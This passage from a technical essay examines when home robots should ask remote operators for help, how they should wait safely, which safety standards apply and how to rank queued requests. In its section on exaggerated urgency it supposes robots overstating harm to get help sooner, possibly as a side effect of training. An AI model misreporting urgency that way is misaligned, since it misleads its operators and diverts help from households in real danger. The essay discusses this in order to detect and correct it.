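The service may not notice for some time, because a missed request leaves no entry in the request log. With the higher threshold in the example above, 860 attempts produce no request, and five of them fail. If staff reviewed 100 of those attempts at random, they would find 0.6 failures on average. Household complaints and other reports of damage are therefore essential, and engineers need fresh examples of failures to recalibrate the threshold after an update.

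### Policies that follow written instructions

Recent work applies these ideas to vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A single policy can attempt many household tasks but often fails. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of 47% for the policy π0.5 and 35% for π0 on the RoboArena benchmark.

*INSIGHT* (2025) trained a model to predict when π0-FAST, a related policy, needs help. For comparison, it also applied conformal calibration to two measures of uncertainty in the policy's output, with a limit of 20% on missed help events. In the simplest test, the policy's training data, the calibration data and the test data all came from the same distribution, so the limit formally applied. A harder test used policies trained on different data, so both the tasks and the robot's behaviour differed from the calibration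 data, much as they would after a fleet update. The study also recorded how early the first request came and how many requests each attempt produced, both of which matter to a service with a queue.

*FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates its threshold on successful attempts, which controls false alarms, whereas the calibration in INSIGHT controls missed requests. The threshold changes during a task because scores vary even when nothing is wrong. FailureSpot calibrates on tasks its detector has seen and then tests it on new ones, where the formal guarantee no longer applies. The evaluation scores individual moments as well as whole attempts. This helps a fleet operator because a detector that reacts only after a glass has fallen may still score well on whole attempts.

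Policies differ in the kind of uncertainty they expose. *AWARE* (2026) explains that OpenVLA produces movements as discrete tokens, much as a language model produces words, whereas π0 uses a different method. Software can measure how uncertain OpenVLA is about its next token, but π0 needs another measure. The policy in *LM-X* (2026) outputs an uncertainty estimate and a progress estimate with each set of movements. A service could use either estimate to trigger help requests, although LM-X doesn't do so.

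Assistron hands control to a person when an image detector finds that the gripper is about to interact with an object and the policy is also about to open or close the gripper. The rule uses no uncertainty estimate and rests on the view that these policies usually interpret the task correctly but fail at the moment of contact. This suits Assistron's intended user, a person with a motor impairment who is already directing the robot by voice and joystick, but it would work badly for an operator shared among several robots. Loading 20 dishes involves 20 grasps and 20 releases, so the robot could request help 40 times even if it would have handled every dish correctly.

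A robot can also respond to a bad score without asking a person. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) distinguishes a policy that is uncertain from one that is incapable, and argues that a robot shouldn't always stop when it detects either problem. An uncertain robot may need only a short answer, while an incapable one needs a takeover or more training. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) tries rewording the instruction, and uses conformal calibration to limit how often the software rewords one that would have worked better unchanged. A home robot could try rewording before joining the queue, if another attempt is safe.

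### One threshold in 100 different homes

Hoque and colleagues formally model a fleet whose robots can start from different conditions, but they assume that the same action has the same effects everywhere. In real homes, a grasp that works on a dry plate under bright light may fail on a wet one in a dim kitchen. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean a small risk in one home and a large one in another.

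A fleet-wide average can hide this. Suppose 40 of the 50 failures in the worked example would happen in homes that resemble the training data, and the robots there request help every time. The other ten would happen in unusual homes, where the robots request help only five times. The fleet still catches 45 of 50 failures and meets its 90% target, but it catches only half of those in the unusual homes. Conversely, a patterned worktop might make the copies of the policy disagree constantly, so that the robot requests help with cups it could easily pick up.

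Giving each home its own 1% ThriftyDAgger budget wouldn't solve this, because robots would ask for help at similar rates everywhere, including in homes where they almost never fail. The service needs to know how often the robot fails at each score in each type of home. A single household can't provide that information quickly, since collecting 99 failures from a robot that fails once a day takes more than three months. The service could start with a threshold based on similar homes, set it a little lower for new customers, and adjust it as results come in.

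Thresholds also become outdated as the policy improves. Suppose training reduces the number of failures from 50 to 10 per 1,000 attempts, while the detector still catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successful attempts. Requests fall only from 140 to 108, even though the robots fail a fifth as often. Moving to the lower threshold would then add about 250 requests for each additional failure caught, up from 49.

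The earlier methods respond differently as a robot's policy improves. SafeDAgger retrained its classifier after every round, and with a fixed threshold the expert's share of the driving fell as the policy improved. ThriftyDAgger keeps requests near the budgeted rate unless someone lowers the budget, which the paper suggests doing once training is over. Sirius-Fleet, the system in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), adapts its detection of trouble to the task. It uses a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, and anomaly predictors that warn of problems ahead. The paper reports better policy performance and less human intervention. The experiments involved five operators and one type of robot arm. The method works best on slow tasks where a person can easily correct a mistake, so a task such as pouring hot water would be a much harder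 test.

### Raising the threshold when operators are busy

It seems sensible for robots to ask for less help when operators are busy. Asking is less valuable when help will arrive late, particularly if the robot can probably finish the task alone. *ThriftyDAgger* suggests a smaller budget for help at night, when fewer people may be available. Wang and colleagues give a commercial example from outside robotics, in which the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its software agents pass customers to human staff when staffing is tight.

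A higher threshold makes the service look better while the robots take more risks. If the fleet switches from the lower threshold to the higher one during a busy evening, requests fall by 58%, from 334 to 140 per 1,000 attempts, and missed failures rise from one to five. The queue shortens and operators respond faster, but the missed failures appear later, as broken dishes and complaints. If managers use the number of requests to decide how many operators to hire, they will underestimate demand and need the higher threshold again the next evening.

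A service can avoid some of this by still recording each time a robot would have asked for help under the normal threshold. Staff can then check what happened after the withheld requests and count them when planning shifts. The service should raise the threshold only for tasks where a mistake does little damage, such as sorting laundry. A robot handling a kettle or a glass should still ask for help when operators are busy and, if possible, put the object down while it waits.

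## Keeping a robot safe while it waits

A robot carrying a glass can safely wait much longer for help if it puts the glass down before asking. Hiring more operators shortens only one of the delays that make up the wait, the time until an operator is free.

### Where the time goes

After the queuing delay, the operator still has to understand the scene and then answer the question or guide the movement. Network delay adds to the wait.

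Waymo's letter to Markey gives a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Sending a picture to the operator and a reply back to the robot therefore adds about 0.3 seconds of network delay for a US centre, or 0.5 seconds for one abroad. The table applies the US figure to two requests from the hypothetical fleet, and all the other times are assumptions. To place the glass, the operator makes 20 small corrections and waits after each one until the picture shows its effect.

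| Part of the wait | Answering whether a bowl is dirty | Guiding a glass into the rack |
|---|---|---|
| Queuing delay | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Understanding the scene | 12 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Answering or moving | 3 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Network delay | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Total | 45.3 seconds | 100 seconds |

With operators abroad, the totals would rise to 45.5 and 104 seconds. Halving the queue would save 15 seconds in either case.

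A Waymo vehicle has to avoid sudden dangers by itself wherever its remote agent works, because even an answer from Michigan takes seconds. Markey's office considers the longer delay from agents abroad a safety risk, but this is a weak objection to remote advice, since the dangerous situations it cites can arise within tenths of a second.

Delays can be much longer than the average. May Mobility told Markey's office that its one-way delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. Motional's signals take 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator but only 80 in the other direction, probably because video contains far more data than a command.

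In teleoperation, what the arm does during each delay matters more than the extra seconds. Suppose an operator is lowering a glass at two centimetres per second when it touches a plate. Even if the operator reacts instantly, the arm pushes six millimetres further before the stop command arrives, or ten if the operator is abroad. Six may be enough to crack the glass. A force limit in the robot's own software could stop the arm much sooner. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that there is no comparable limit for remote assistance in research or federal standards.

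A picture taken when the robot asks for help can also go out of date while the request waits in the queue. It may show an empty floor where a toddler is now sitting. The operator therefore needs a live picture, and the robot should check the scene again before it acts on the answer.

### Four robots waiting for help

Safe waiting time is how long a robot can hold its fallback state before the delay itself creates a hazard. It varies widely between situations, even within the same house. The durations in these four cases are illustrative.

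Waiting is easiest for a robot that is in a corner and holding nothing. It folds its arms, locks its wheels and stays there, perhaps for two hours. But if it has stopped behind a door, someone may push the door into it, and if its battery runs out, it can no longer report to the service that it is stuck. The robot could avoid both problems by driving to its charger before requesting help, provided it can still determine its location.

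Standing still on a stair landing is dangerous. A resident carrying a laundry basket downstairs may not see the robot, so it might have less than a minute to get out of the way, and in a fire it would have no time. Backing up a metre or two along the route it has just taken is a better fallback, because that route was clear moments earlier. But a cat may have moved behind it since then, or the robot may have stopped because it lost track of its position, in which case it could reverse over the edge. If the robot can't move safely, it should at least light up and sound a warning. Unlocking its wheels would let a resident push it aside, but it might also roll down the stairs.

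Suppose a robot is holding a pan of hot oil beside a lit gas hob when its policy becomes unsure. It may have only 20 seconds before the oil becomes a serious fire risk. An operator who needs 50 seconds to understand the scene would be too late even with no queue, so hiring more operators wouldn't help. The robot itself has to set the pan down on a heatproof surface and turn off the hob. This can fail if the only free surface is a plastic tray, or if the pan tips when the gripper opens, so the robot should find a suitable spot before it picks up the pan.

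A two-legged robot can't switch off while standing, because it needs constant small movements to stay upright. Instead, it can kneel or sit and then lock its joints. A robot that is only unsure which cupboard the plates belong in might safely stand for ten minutes and then sit without help, but one whose leg motor fails may have less than a second to get down. The balancing software should run on the robot, so that a lost connection doesn't make it fall. The robot also needs clear floor to kneel or sit on, and a child may be in the way.

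A robot can include its estimated safe waiting time in the help request and shorten the estimate as the battery drains or the pan heats up. The service also needs to estimate how often the wait for an operator will exceed that time, which depends on how many operators are on duty.

### Can an unanswered request be harmless?

Interiano wrote in Aurora's letter that the company designs its trucks on the principle that a truck's safety should not be affected if nobody responds to its request, for whatever reason. The truck's fallback is to pull off the road, which works for many problems. Markey's office objects that such designs assume a vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance.

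The assumption is even harder to justify in a kitchen. A safe place for a robot's arm depends on what it is holding, and some hazards continue after the robot stops. For example, a robot that freezes while filling a bath leaves the tap running, and one that freezes while ironing may leave the iron face down on a shirt.

A home robot can come closer to Aurora's principle if it confirms before each risky step that it will be able to stop safely. It would lift a pan only if a free heatproof surface were within reach, and turn on a tap only if it could also turn it off. But it would refuse some useful work. For example, it might not carry soup to the dining room because there is nowhere to put the bowl down on the way.

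Reaching a safe state may also depend on the policy that has just become uncertain. If steam on the camera makes copies of the policy disagree about the dishwasher rack, they may also be wrong about the worktop. A separate set-down routine, which lowers the object slowly until a force sensor detects the surface, would probably be more reliable. Engineers could test it thousands of times with different objects, because it does only one thing.

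Some failures would remain, such as a wet glass slipping during the set-down or a leg motor failing before the robot can sit. A home robot could reasonably meet Aurora's principle when folding towels or wiping a table. Before allowing it to handle hot oil, a company would need strong evidence that the robot can put the pan down safely, so 1X has good reason to block cooking on NEO at first.

### When the connection drops

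The fallback also matters when a connection fails during a session. In remote assistance, the robot's software has been in control throughout. When the connection drops, Motional's vehicles move to a safe position, or stay in one, and stop. Waymo's vehicles can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

If the connection fails while a human is directly controlling a robot, the commands suddenly stop. Tesla told Markey in a letter that its system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands. The letter is inconsistent about when an operator can take control, since it sets a limit of 2 miles per hour in one place and requires a stationary vehicle in another. It doesn't describe what happens if the connection fails once the vehicle is moving. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour for remote driving, a vehicle travels about 4.5 metres every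 second.

A robot arm that keeps following its last command could drive a glass into the rack after the operator's screen has frozen. Each command therefore needs an expiry time. May Mobility's remote assistance system blocks expired commands. Suppose a home robot ignores any command more than 0.4 seconds old. A typical delay of 0.15 seconds would not interrupt the movement, and an arm moving at five centimetres per second would travel less than two centimetres on an outdated command. A delay of half a second, May Mobility's worst case, would interrupt it. A longer expiry time would reduce these interruptions but let the arm travel further.

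How the arm stops also matters. If the operator was pressing a plate into a tight slot, an arm that holds its exact position will keep pressing. It should instead reduce the force while keeping its grip on the plate.

The policy shouldn't resume the task after a lost connection. The operator may have left the glass tilted in a half-closed gripper, a position that none of the policy's demonstrations included. LazyDAgger's test for ending help won't work here, because it compares the policy's movements with the human's current ones, and there are none after the connection drops. It is safer for the robot to stay in its fallback state until an operator reconnects and looks at the scene again.

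A planned handover can be smoother. The operator first puts the object down or brings the arm to a stable position. The software then shows the policy's next movement on screen without carrying it out. If the movement looks right, the operator approves it. The robot starts slowly while the operator watches for a few seconds, because leaving earlier saves the operator little time if the robot immediately gets stuck again and has to rejoin the queue.

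### What safety standards and machinery law cover

The international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014. ISO last confirmed the standard in 2020 and still listed it as current in June 2026.

The standard defines a protective stop as a safety interruption that allows the robot's motion to end in an orderly way. It defines a safe state as a condition in which the robot "does not present an impending hazard". A robot that halts smoothly with hot oil beside a flame has made a protective stop but has not reached a safe state. The definition of a safe state also has no time limit, so a robot can be in a safe state when it sends its request and become dangerous a minute later without moving.

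Manufacturers also have to consider how uncertain a robot's autonomous decisions are and what hazards wrong ones could cause. This would include a policy's uncertainty about where to put a hot pan.

A second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. A 2024 draft of that edition has separate clauses on power failure, instability while carrying loads, and connection and disconnection. Its clause on using a single command device for several robots could be relevant to a remote operator's console, and its clause on moving robots in emergencies could help with the robot on the stair landing. The 2014 edition also covers pets and property where appropriate, but the 2024 draft is limited primarily to human safety, so it would cover a broken wine glass mainly because someone could get cut.

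A separate project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still at the committee draft stage in June 2026. According to ISO's proposal for the project, no ISO safety standard for such robots existed or was in development. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline.

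The finished standard probably won't apply to a two-legged robot in a home. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For household robots, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. Makers of home robots could still use the draft's methods for preventing falls.

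The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, addresses remote supervision. According to HMS Networks, an industrial networking company, section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to let a supervisor receive information about it remotely. HMS Networks presents this requirement as part of a function for stopping the machinery safely from a distance. ISO's 2024 draft standard includes an annex relating it to the regulation's essential requirements, which suggests that its drafters expect the regulation to apply to service robots.

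Stopping a home robot remotely would help if it were driving towards a child, but could make matters worse if it were moving a pan away from a flame, so the operator also needs a command that makes the robot put the pan down. An operator who can receive information from 100 robots may still be busy with one when another needs help.

### Evidence of harm from waiting robots

The best-documented harm from delayed remote help is the added congestion during the San Francisco power cut. Information about other incidents is scarce. Markey asked the seven companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none, Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter.

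There is no comparable documented case of a robot in a private home causing harm because it had stopped or was waiting for remote help. This is weak evidence of safety, because home robots such as NEO had barely begun to reach customers by late 2026. Minor accidents may also be hard to discover. US companies must report certain robotaxi crashes to the federal road safety regulator, but a hand scalded in a kitchen might be recorded only in the manufacturer's complaints log.

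Companies can test their fallback states before customers depend on them. Engineers could set up a mock kitchen with cold water instead of hot oil, interrupt a robot at random moments during a chore, cut its network connection and leave it alone for an hour. If 60 independent trials produced no hazard, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure, and engineers would have to repeat them after any update that changed how the robot stops or puts things down.

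## Choosing whom to help first when the robots' software is fixed

When the robots' software is fixed, the allocation rule only has to limit the harm done while robots wait for an operator. If the robots learn from each intervention, as in Fleet-DAgger, the choice of which one to help first also affects how well the robots work later.

### One operator and three robots

Three robots from the hypothetical fleet are waiting for one operator. Robot A is holding a pan of hot soup, robot B has stopped at a cupboard because it can't tell where the plates go, and robot C is blocking a stair. The harm figures are assumptions, and one unit of harm equals a minute of minor inconvenience.

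| Robot | Harm per minute | Handling time | Harm per minute divided by handling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, holding a pan | 10 | 5 minutes | 2 |
| B, stuck at a cupboard | 1 | 1 minute | 1 |
| C, blocking a stair | 6 | 2 minutes | 3 |

Each robot causes harm until the operator has finished helping it. If the operator helps C, then A, then B, she finishes with them after 2, 7 and 8 minutes, and the total harm is 6 × 2 + 10 × 7 + 1 × 8 = 90. The next table compares five rules, assuming the requests arrived in the order A, B, C and B's policy is the most uncertain, followed by A's and then C's.

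| Rule | Order | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty | B-A-C | 109 |
| First come, first served | A-B-C | 104 |
| Highest harm per minute | A-C-B | 100 |
| Shortest job | B-C-A | 99 |
| Highest harm per minute divided by handling time | C-A-B | 90 |

First come, first served is easy to explain to customers, but C has to wait on the stair while the operator sorts out B's plates. Ranking by uncertainty does even worse here. An uncertainty estimate can help decide whether a robot should ask for help, but it doesn't measure the consequences of a delay. B may be highly uncertain about where the plates go while C is quite certain that its wheel has jammed, which would put B ahead of C.

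The last rule in the table is Smith's rule, which Wang and colleagues trace to a 1956 paper by Smith. Comparing two neighbouring robots in the queue, A and C, shows why it works. Helping A first makes C wait five extra minutes at 6 units of harm a minute, which adds 30 units. Helping C first makes A wait two extra minutes at 10 units a minute, which adds 20, so C should go first. In general, the robot with the higher ratio of harm per minute to time needed for help should go first, and swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order reduces the total harm. When every job takes equally long, the rule ranks robots by harm per minute.

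The ranking stays the same if harm stops when help begins. Every total in the table would fall by 63 units, because each robot's harm during its own handling time is the same in any order. Uncertain handling times don't change the best fixed order either, as long as the averages are right, because the expected total depends only on those averages.

New jobs also keep arriving while the operator works. According to Niño-Mora's *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2023), Klimov proved that ranking jobs by a priority score for each type is still optimal when jobs arrive at random, some return after service, and the harm from waiting grows at a constant rate for every job. A robot that gets stuck again soon after an operator frees it is an example of a returning job. But many household problems don't meet the last condition, because waiting may do no harm until the robot's safe waiting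 time runs out.

### When the pan can't wait seven minutes

Suppose that A's gripper motor is overheating and will drop the pan in six minutes. Smith's rule still puts C first, so the operator would finish with A after seven minutes, a minute after the soup had spilled. Of the orders that meet the deadline, A-C-B has the lowest total weighted delay, at 100 compared with 90 for Smith's order. That small increase is worth accepting to avoid a scald.

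Giving A a higher harm rate doesn't properly solve the problem. Smith's rule would put A ahead of C if A's rate were above 15 units a minute. But if the gripper could hold on for eight minutes, the operator could help C first and still reach A in time, so the higher rate would needlessly add 10 units of harm. The right order depends on A's deadline and on how long the other robots will take, neither of which is included in A's ratio.

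With three robots, software can check all six orders, discard those that miss the deadline and choose the one with the lowest total weighted waiting time. Twenty robots have more than two quintillion possible orders, so a service would need a shortcut. It could follow Smith's rule until that would make a robot miss its deadline, and then move that robot forward. This won't always find the best order, but it is easy to check.

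Average handling times aren't enough to decide whom to help first when a robot has a deadline. If helping A takes five minutes on average but exceeds its six-minute deadline in a quarter of cases, the pan will fall a quarter of the time even if A is helped first. If the deadline were four minutes, no order would reliably save the pan, and the operator would do better to send A a quick command to set it down.

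### Robots that change while nobody helps them

Smith's rule ranks robots that have already asked for help, but some robots that are still working are about to get stuck. A few seconds of help for a robot carrying a full tray past a dog might prevent a much longer job.

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multirobot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) models the choice of which robots to help as a restless bandit. A multi-armed bandit is a set of slot machines from which a gambler repeatedly chooses one to play. In the classic version, a machine changes only when someone plays it. Gittins and Jones showed that, under certain conditions, the gambler does best by calculating a score for each machine separately and always playing the one with the highest score. In a restless bandit, machines also change when nobody plays them, as a robot does when it works alone. Finding the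 best strategy is then intractable in general, even if every change is perfectly predictable.

In Dahiya and colleagues' model, a fleet of robots shares a smaller number of identical operators. Each robot must pass a series of waypoints, and at each one it is either working normally or stuck. In each time step, it may advance, switch between normal and stuck, or stay as it is. An operator's help changes the probabilities of these outcomes, and a stuck robot cannot recover without it. Each time step before a robot reaches its goal adds a penalty, and an operator's help adds a further one.

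A robot with seven waypoints has about 15 possible states. Four robots have about 50,000 combinations of states, and 25 robots have more than 10²⁹. Dahiya and colleagues therefore use the Whittle index, which they calculate for each robot separately.

Imagine charging a robot a price, λ, for each step of an operator's attention. When attention is cheap, the robot should buy it. When it is expensive, the robot should carry on alone. The Whittle index is the lowest price at which leaving the robot alone is at least as good as helping it. In symbols, the index of state x is:

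w(x) = the smallest λ for which Q(x, 1) ≥ Q(x, 0)

Q(x, a) = C(x, a) + λa + γ × (expected lowest cost from the next state onwards)

Here a is 1 if an operator helps and 0 if not, C is the cost of the current step, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The expected later cost includes the price of any future help. At each step, the available operators go to the robots with the highest positive indices.

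A simple case shows how the index relates to Smith's rule. Suppose a stuck robot causes h units of harm per minute, and an operator has a probability p of freeing it in each minute, after which it needs no more help. If nobody ever helps, the total discounted harm is h/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to the cost of helping for one minute gives:

h/(1 − γ) = h + λ + γ(1 − p)h/(1 − γ), so λ = γph/(1 − γ)

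The average handling time is 1/p minutes, so the index is proportional to harm per minute divided by average handling time, as in Smith's rule. With γ = 0.95, robots C, A and B have indices of 57, 38 and 19. The Whittle index has the advantage that it can also be used to value helping robots that aren't stuck yet.

The index is well defined only if the problem is "indexable", meaning that as the price of help rises, the set of states in which the robot should carry on alone never shrinks. If a robot should carry on alone at a price of 5 but buy help at a price of 6, there is no single price at which the decision changes.

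Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions for indexability that engineers can check separately for each robot and waypoint. When the operator can guide the robot to its next waypoint equally well whether or not it is stuck, the problem is always indexable. When the operator can only return a stuck robot to normal at the same waypoint, the conditions require that the robot doesn't get stuck too often when working alone and that the operator has a good enough chance of freeing it. These conditions are stricter than necessary. Of 1,000 random examples with a discount factor of 0.95, 992 were indexable, but only 607 met the conditions.

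In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, small enough to calculate the best possible policy, the index policy's cost was mostly within 5% of the optimum. It did worse relative to the optimum as the number of robots per operator rose. In larger simulations, with up to 25 robots, it beat every alternative the study tried. The worst alternative sent operators to stuck robots and chose randomly when more robots were stuck than there were operators.

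There was no human trial, and the model leaves out much of an operator's work. It assumes that operators can switch robots at every step without losing time and that the software is given every probability in advance. A new home service would have to estimate how often its robots get stuck in each situation and how much an operator helps. It could estimate handling times and rough harm rates much sooner, so Smith's rule with deadlines seems the better starting point.

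Whittle conjectured that the index policy's average performance approaches the optimum as the numbers of robots and operators grow in a fixed ratio, with a fixed mix of robot types. Dahiya and colleagues compared the policy with the optimum only in fleets of up to four robots, so their results can't show whether it gets closer to the optimum in a fleet of 100.

### When a robot may solve its own problem

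The assumption that a stuck robot never frees itself is also doubtful, since Waymo says its vehicles resolve most of their requests before an agent answers. The chance that a request resolves itself can change which one a person should answer first, as in an example from Wang and colleagues. One software task incurs a penalty of 4 units for every period of delay and has a 75% chance of finding its own answer by searching. Another incurs 1 unit and has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, a person should answer the one with the higher penalty first, for an expected total penalty of 6.10, compared with 6.14 in the opposite order.

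Adding a third task, which costs 0.5 units per period and which only the person can answer, reverses the order. The person should now start with the task that has the 10% chance, for a cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. The urgent task will probably be answered without the person in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third. The first two tasks haven't changed, so no score based on each task alone could produce both choices.

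Wang and colleagues' own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other if they shared the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. Still, they found that approximate scores for individual tasks can be useful. The difference in the two-task example is less than 1%.

### Learning which robot a person would choose

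In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict which robot a human operator would choose to help. They recorded each person's choices with four robots, few enough to watch at once, and used the model to choose among twelve. This approach avoids estimating harm for every household situation, which would take a lot of work.

The model gives each robot a score based on its current state. The probability that the person chooses a robot is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the robots. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The model therefore learns from comparisons, in which a robot the person passed over may also have needed help, just less than the chosen one. In simulations with twelve robots, a simpler model that treated every unchosen robot as not needing help agreed with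 a known scoring rule 32% of the time, compared with 79% for the comparison model.

Twelve people then supervised twelve simulated robots in a video game, steering them past hazards to a goal. In some trials they chose the robots themselves, and in others the software moved them to the robot with the highest predicted score every 15 time steps. The robots performed significantly better when the software chose. People also found the work easier, rating it 4.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.9. But once they had seen their actual scores, they didn't feel significantly more successful when the software chose. In an earlier pilot, the software only highlighted the suggested robot. This tended to confuse people, who preferred automatic switching.

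The physical demonstration was much smaller, and one of the study's authors drove at most three small wheeled robots. The method learns an operator's habits, good or bad. One participant's model favoured robots near the goal and another's favoured robots near health packs, because the robots trained by each person tended to fail in different places. A service with 50 operators would have to decide whose choices to copy and collect new choices after every policy update. More importantly, operators who watch four robots may choose the most alarming one, as people often do. In the three-robot example, the pan is the most alarming, but C should go first if there is no deadline.

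### Matching the problem to the right person

The rules so far treat operators as interchangeable. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) considers which person should help one robot. Its method, ARFA, chooses between a remote operator and a local one near the robot.

ARFA starts with no knowledge of the operators' abilities and updates its estimates after each failure they deal with. For a new failure, it calculates:

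score = capability × (urgency × (1 + past performance) / (1 + urgency) − workload share)

Capability is the average of three ratings, each from 0 to 1, of how well the operator meets the failure's physical, mental and time demands. Past performance is higher for operators who have resolved failures quickly. Workload share is the fraction of all recovery time so far that the operator has spent. ARFA assigns the failure to the operator with the highest score.

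In the user study, 20 people worked in ten pairs with a nursing robot that collected medicines from shelves. In each pair, a remote operator used a screen and a local operator wore an augmented-reality headset. Both solved small Sudoku puzzles until the robot interrupted one of them with a simulated failure, such as a hidden box or an object too large to grasp. Each pair spent 20 minutes handling failures so that ARFA could learn their abilities, then completed two trials with ARFA and two with random assignment.

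| Average result | Random assignment | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Total time spent in failures | 313 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Time to finish the task | 633 seconds | 572 seconds |
| Failures resolved within their time limit | 69% | 85% |
| Remote operator's success rate | 40.5% | 55% |
| Difference between operators' recovery times | 132 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

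All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Random assignment is a weak comparison, though, because the local operators resolved nearly every failure in time under either method. A simple rule that assigned objects too large for the gripper to the local operators might have achieved part of the gain. Genua and colleagues also set the urgency of each failure themselves, and they used only one robot, so the study didn't test how to choose which robot to help first.

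The formula can favor the less capable operator when urgency is low. Suppose the urgency is 0.1, and two operators have the same past performance of 0.5 and have each done half the work. The part in brackets is then about −0.36. Multiplying it by capability gives a fully capable operator −0.36 and a half-capable one −0.18, so the half-capable operator gets the job. A service using this method should subtract workload after multiplying by capability.

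In a home, the person near the robot is usually a resident. ARFA's workload balancing would give this customer more work whenever the remote operators were busy. A company could instead use ARFA's skill estimates to choose among its own staff, and ask the resident only when no one else can help.

### Robots that never reach the front

Robot B has a ratio of 1, so Smith's rule always puts it behind robots like A. If another request like A's always arrives before the operator finishes the last one, B never gets help. B's owner may not mind an hour's delay, but will mind if the plates are still on the counter the next morning.

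A common remedy is to raise a request's priority as it waits. If B's ratio rises by 0.1 every minute, B will overtake a new request like A's after a little more than ten minutes. Helping B first then makes the other robot wait one more minute, which adds 10 units of harm, and saves B five minutes, which prevents 5. The rule therefore adds a net 5 units of harm each time, and the extra minute carries over to later requests until there is a gap in the queue. A service might accept that for a pan that can safely wait, but not for one with a deadline. It could also promise every household a maximum wait and treat the end of that wait as a deadline.

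Dividing by handling time creates another kind of unfairness. If two robots block identical stairs but one takes twice as long to help because the home is cluttered, that robot gets half the priority, and its owner may wait longer every time for the same fee. A service should therefore track waiting times by household as well as across the fleet. Harm also depends on who lives there. A robot that stops while bringing a drink is a nuisance to most people but a serious problem for someone who can't get out of bed. Similar questions come up in healthcare. *Incorporating Healthcare Motivated Constraints in Restless Bandit Based Resource Allocation*, by Prins, Mate and colleagues, discusses a health worker who has to monitor and serve many tuberculosis patients, and argues for building practitioners' expertise into such systems.

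### Interrupting help in progress

Suppose C gets stuck on the stair one minute after the operator has started helping A. A still needs four minutes, so its ratio is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5, and C's is 3. Switching to C appears better. Counting from that moment, finishing A first causes 76 units of harm and helping C first causes 72.

But the operator has to make sense of A's kitchen again after returning to it. If that takes 50 seconds, switching loses about 80 units and is worse than finishing A. Both Dahiya and colleagues' model and Swamy and colleagues' software move operators between robots without counting this time, so an operator could keep switching between two robots with similar priorities without helping either one much.

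Interruptions are also riskier for some tasks. An operator can leave a robot waiting at a cupboard almost immediately, but if the robot is holding a pan, the operator has to make it put the pan down first. A sensible rule would be to interrupt an operator only when no other operator can meet the new request's deadline and the current robot can reach a stable position first.

### Exaggerated urgency

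Every rule that uses harm favors robots that overstate it. If B reports 5 units a minute instead of 1, its ratio rises to 5 and the order becomes B-C-A. B gets help seven minutes earlier, but actual total harm rises from 90 to 99. Reporting a handling time of 12 seconds instead of one minute would have the same effect.

A robot can overstate urgency without a motive. Its harm estimate may be too high, for instance because it mistakes a toy pan for a real one. Engineers could also cause this by training a policy to finish chores quickly, if reporting higher urgency brings help sooner. The service should therefore calculate urgency from facts it can check, such as what is in the gripper and where the robot is standing. Operators can record how urgent each problem turned out to be, and engineers can correct a robot model or software version that regularly overstates it.

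Customers do have a motive to exaggerate, especially if an app offers them an "urgent" button. If everyone presses it, all the robots appear equally harmful, and Smith's rule becomes shortest job first. One solution is to charge customers for the harm that jumping the queue causes to others. Moving B to the front adds 6 units of harm for C and 10 for A, so B's owner would pay the equivalent of 16 units to save 7 and would have no reason to press the button.

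Such a charge would work for plates and laundry, but a family shouldn't have to pay before an operator deals with a hot pan. The button could be free for safety problems, and an operator could quickly check each report. At 15 seconds per check, 20 false alarms would take five minutes, as long as it takes to help A.

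## Choosing whom to help when the robots learn from the help

If an operator's actions also train the fleet's policy, helping one robot can prevent requests from many others. Helping the robot in most danger may not provide the most useful training data. Suppose one robot from the hypothetical fleet has stopped on a stair with a jammed wheel, while another is unsure how to load an unfamiliar dishwasher rack. Moving the first robot is urgent but adds almost nothing to the policy's training, because the problem is mechanical. The second robot can wait safely, but helping it could also train the policy for many other homes that may have the same rack.

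### How long a lesson can wait

Suppose 30 of the 100 homes have this rack, each of their robots sends one request about it a day, and each request takes 90 seconds. The rack takes 45 minutes of operator time a day. If the policy needs 20 five-minute demonstrations to learn the rack, teaching it takes 100 minutes and saves that much operator time in a little over two days.

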